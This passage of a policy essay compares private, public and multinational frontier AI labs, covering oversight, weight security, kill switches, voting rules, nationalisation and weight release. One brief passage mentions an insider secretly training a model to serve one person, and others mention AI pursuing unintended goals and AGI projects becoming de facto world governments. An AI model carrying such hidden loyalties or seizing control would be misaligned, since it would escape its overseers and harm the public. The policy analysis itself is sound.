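At that scale, backing an existing lab strengthens a current competitor, while founding a public institution adds a new one. A multinational body could reduce the number of competitors if it absorbed its members' companies. EFAI doesn't do this, so Europe will have one more lab, but it is too small and too focused on other approaches to make other labs race.

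Abecassis and colleagues expect a new competitor to make the existing companies behave better. If their partnership committed itself to responsible development, it might attract researchers who distrust the companies, which would then have to improve to keep their staff. Anthropic is a partial precedent. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and after it published rules in 2023 for handling dangerous models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. But Anthropic also became one of the strongest competitors in the AI race.

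### Who checks a lab that the state owns?

A regulator can fine a private lab without embarrassing a minister, unless the state has bought shares in it, as the Canadian government has in Cohere. With a public lab, the same government may set the targets, fund the work and judge whether the model is safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient. A government founding an AI lab could separate the two roles from the start and let outside experts test the models and publish their findings.

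In a multinational body, each member can question what the others approve. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks this would lead to safer decisions because members would have to share and discuss evidence instead of following one leader's orders. That is plausible when the members have different interests, but less so when they all badly want the lab to succeed. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and also helped launch EFAI, so it would be judging its own project if EFAI released a general-purpose model.

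### Protecting the weights

RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. A lab at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but would need level 4 or 5 to resist a determined state. In 2024 Belfield reported that no company had reached level 3. Companies have since tightened their security, but resisting a foreign intelligence service is much harder.

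The top security levels would change how researchers live and work. Many secure government sites ban personal phones, put staff in cramped, windowless rooms, and investigate their finances and foreign relatives. Some accept only citizens, a restriction that American companies may not impose unless the government requires it. Belfield therefore doubts that companies will go this far unless the government requires the same of their competitors and helps them all. State support would help whichever kind of institution runs the programme, but the restrictions would slow research and exclude many of the foreign staff that a middle power's lab needs.

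Public ownership alone doesn't make a lab secure. Many public models are trained on academic supercomputers, which outside researchers log in to every day. A company's own data centre has fewer users, so it is easier to protect. In May 2020 intruders used stolen login details to get into several academic supercomputers, and centres in Edinburgh, Jülich and Switzerland cut off outside access while they investigated. Jülich now runs the Jupiter supercomputer, and the Swiss centre trained the Apertus language model.

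A multinational lab gives spies more people, sites and governments to target. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British delegation.

### Who commands the system?

A private lab's managers decide how to use its models, within the law. In a public institution, ministers make the final decision, and they already command the police and the army. Their control is reassuring as long as they answer to parliament and the courts. But a very capable model could do work that now takes thousands of officials, any of whom might refuse an unlawful order, so a leader who controlled such a model alone would need fewer people to cooperate.

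Some researchers worry about the concentration of power most in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, considers an extreme case in *AGI and World Government*. If AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

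Another Forethought paper, *An international project to develop AGI*, sets out in unusual detail who would control a multinational project. It bases the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project, ban frontier training outside it, and hire one or more companies to build the system.

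The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take ordinary decisions alone and could not be outvoted. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Those eight would together hold 15 per cent of the votes, just enough to reach the voting threshold with American support.

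To support these voting rules, half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. The proposal concedes that Washington might reject this, and suggests instead letting each country destroy only its own chips.

The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted weights. With a method called secret sharing, a set number of members can rebuild the key together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. This protects stored copies well but protects a model in use less, because chips normally need the weights in readable form.

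### What could the United States do with its labs?

Middle powers are deciding which lab to build up. The United States already has the leading labs, so a state programme there would have to work with them, compete with them or take them over. The main proposals differ in who would train the models and who would have final authority.

| Proposal | Who would train frontier models | Who would have the last word |
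|---|---|---|
| Partnership with several labs | The private labs | Each lab, within conditions set by the government |
| Single centralised project | One public or public-private organisation | The US government |
| Nationalisation | The existing labs, under state ownership | The US government |
| National AI laboratory | The private labs; the laboratory would test models | Each lab, for its own models |
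| Allied partnership | A joint project with companies and allied states | The US government, after consulting its partners |

Nationalisation has supporters and opponents across the political spectrum. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control, always with the same arguments about safety, jobs and sharing the wealth.

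Belfield thinks full nationalisation is unlikely for practical reasons. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring years of lawsuits. The technology sector also makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so nationalisation could crash the stock market, which no government would want.

**A national AI laboratory** would be much cheaper. FAS wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a centre that would test models, develop technical standards and advise on export controls. A small first version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the full version to an existing software centre with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

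The laboratory would mainly improve inspection. An official deciding whether to restrict a model could ask experts who don't work for its developer or a competitor. The June order against Fable 5 shows why this would be useful, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The laboratory would not need to be secret or enormous, and a middle power could copy it without training any models of its own.

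**The allied partnership**, which Belfield proposes, would develop in five phases:

1. The United States, its allies and several companies agree on a pilot. They order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers have already claimed the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies, and trains a frontier model there. It tests the model before, during and after training.
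3. If this succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and model. They make a similar decision every year or two.
4. Chip makers sell their newest products to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Private labs join, or work with older chips and smaller models.
5. The partnership offers China and other adversaries evidence about its training runs, in the hope of agreeing on limits that each side can verify.

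The fourth phase would come close to banning private frontier training without formally doing so. Belfield accepts that it could reduce the number of projects from about four to one.

Belfield ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse. The partnership ranks second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The argument about sharing costs has also weakened since 2024, when Belfield thought that clusters costing hundreds of billions would be a huge gamble even for the biggest companies, because a handful of American companies together now spend that much every year.

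Belfield expects Washington to consult allies but make the final decisions itself, as it does with the F-35 fighter, so allies could still lose access to a model they had helped to pay for. One version of the plan would reduce this risk by giving a licensed organisation in each country a copy of the model's weights, which is much more useful to a middle power than a seat on a committee.

### What Washington has done so far

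By December 2026 the leading American labs were still private companies, but the government had become more involved with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "soft nationalization" and expects it to happen in stages. The government would first demand information about the labs' work, then set conditions on their releases, then bring some of their work inside defence and intelligence agencies. Formal nationalisation would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

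The information stage began in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but several labs voluntarily continued to let government experts test their models.

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who could set limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having such a veto. The dispute is a good argument for keeping labs private, because a nationalised lab could hardly have refused. But Anthropic's managers are unelected, and another company might set worse limits.

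In June an executive order created a voluntary scheme that gives the government 30 days of access to new models before their release. According to The Cairo Review, several executives now think that officials expect them to take part. The order didn't require a licence for new models, but within weeks the Commerce Department showed with Fable 5 that it could restrict one anyway.

Trump also suggested in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that a month later OpenAI's Sam Altman floated the idea of leading AI companies giving five per cent of their shares to US sovereign funds. A five per cent stake would give the public a share of the profits but very little control.

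On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that the president called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. These measures are sensible, but each company still decides whether to release a model.

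Five days later Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The group therefore puts a regulator of the AI companies and one of their biggest customers under an intelligence chief. That may help officials act quickly, but it does little to separate inspection from the government's own interest in using the models.

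### How China steers its labs

China's leading labs are mostly private too. The Cairo Review describes the government's approach as "state steering". Officials can allocate computing power, give companies informal instructions, require them to register models, and direct state-owned firms to buy or cooperate. They therefore have less need to own the labs.

Beijing also has reasons not to take over China's private AI labs. The labs depend on young engineers, commercial customers and open research, and a takeover could drive away the people who made them successful. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably consider a takeover mainly in a war or severe crisis, or if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance. Even then, it would probably try tighter licensing and direct instructions first. Because the state can direct labs without owning them, private ownership is a poor guide to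 a Chinese lab's independence.

Each government may misread the other. Chinese analysts see American labs working with intelligence agencies and conclude that the US government is building a weapon, while American analysts treat Chinese labs as already nationalised. Both conclusions encourage more state control.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the main paper on whether to centralise Western AGI development. It tentatively argues against centralising but stresses that the question is very uncertain.

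A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. But regulators could also restrain several competing companies, and competition sometimes helps safety, because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish research to seem more responsible. A single project could either ease or intensify competition with China. Pooling Western chips might create a longer lead, which would leave more time to stop and test. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

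The security argument is just as mixed. A single project has fewer systems to defend and gets more help from intelligence agencies. But it is also a more tempting target, and the government could protect several labs if it chose to.

Forethought opposes centralising on balance, mainly because it could concentrate power. If a project had no competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as an insider training the model to secretly serve one person. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. Its founders could write checks into its charter, but a later government could remove those checks more easily than it could get rid of a rival company.

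How much weight to give concentration of power depends on how large the other risks are. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend at under ten per cent. Someone who thinks it is fifty per cent could accept more concentration of power in return for time to make the technology safe.

Forethought's international proposal favours a temporary monopoly because even a few months' pause could be extremely valuable once AI starts to speed up AI research. It relies on several democracies to restrain one another. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

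Forethought argues that a market can support two developers if total revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI. If that cost is $500 billion and total revenue is $1.2 trillion, two companies could each spend $500 billion, earn $600 billion and still make a profit. Forethought is responding to some people's view that the debate is pointless because rising costs will eventually leave only one developer.

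A compromise would centralise only the riskiest work. One organisation would pretrain the largest models, and private companies would adapt them and compete to sell the results. Alternatively, several labs could keep developing their own models, but the leading lab would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

This debate gives a middle power one reason to have its own developer. A capable lab outside the United States would add experts who can spot problems in American models, and it would answer to a different government. However, a well-funded testing institute could do much of this for far less money.

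### Was the Manhattan Project a state lab?

People who want a large state AI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The army directed the work, but contractors did most of it. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The government paid for everything and owned the plants and the bombs.

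The Manhattan Project is at least as strong an argument for hiring existing organisations as for building new ones. Los Alamos was a new institution, but its scientists came largely from universities, and DuPont already knew how to build complicated factories.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker on money and motivation. Atomic bombs had no commercial market in 1942, so the government had to be the only customer. AI companies have investors and millions of users, and already spend far more than most governments could. The Manhattan Project also had first claim on scarce materials in a war economy. As Belfield notes, its funds were hidden even from Congress and the vice president, and no democracy should want to repeat that secrecy for AI.

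The Manhattan Project's history supports the worry that a race is hard to stop. Many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work went on, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds.

A middle power that joins an American AI project could later lose access to the technology, as Britain did with nuclear weapons. Britain contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and under a 1943 agreement the United States needed British consent to use the bomb. The agreement didn't secure Britain's access to the technology, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

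### Would a mission to build trustworthy AI make a public lab safer?

Petropoulos and colleagues want CERN for AI to specialise in trustworthy AI and to build that mission into its hiring, training and decision-making. One clear advantage of a public lab is that it has no investors demanding revenue, so it can delay a model that fails its safety tests.

The objection is that governments have their own reasons to hurry. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves want the institute to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from its first day, while preparing it to advance the most capable systems responsibly. Abecassis and colleagues commit to responsible AI but also promise stronger military capabilities. These aims are compatible in calm periods, but if a rival announced a breakthrough just as testers found a problem, ministers might well tell the lab to release its model anyway.

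Both private and public AI organisations have already shifted their missions under pressure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to benefit humanity, then created a profit-making arm because it needed money for computing. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. The institute still does serious safety testing, but the change shows that a government can redirect a public body quickly.

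A mission statement is therefore weak protection by itself. A rule against deploying any model without independent testers' approval would be stronger, especially if ministers had to publish their reasons for overriding the testers. A government could attach the same rule to its funding for Mistral or Cohere, so the rule is not a strong reason to found a new lab.

### Should a public lab release its weights?

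Public labs often promise to publish their weights, and the EU's Grand Challenge requires it. Open release spreads power, because no minister or company can then cut users off or charge them a monopoly price. But anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it after discovering a danger.

The risk of publishing a model depends mainly on how capable it is compared with those already available. Publishing Apertus gave attackers almost nothing, since they could already download better models. A public lab that matched the frontier would find it much harder to decide whether to publish. The strongest closed models are much better at cyber-attacks than open ones, and publishing a similar model would give any criminal group the same ability.

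Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Cairo Review warns that if the US government keeps intervening unpredictably, other countries will turn to open Chinese models because they can count on access to them. A Western public lab that published good models could offer an alternative.

Forethought's international project would require a two-thirds majority to release model weights. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founding members but assume, for illustration, that they will license their models. Either approach is safer for a frontier lab than a founding promise to publish everything. A simple rule would be to release a model once independent testers find that it adds little to what attackers can already do with free ones. Most public models so far would pass immediately. A frontier model might pass after some months, which would give defenders time to use it to find and fix their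 own weaknesses before its release.
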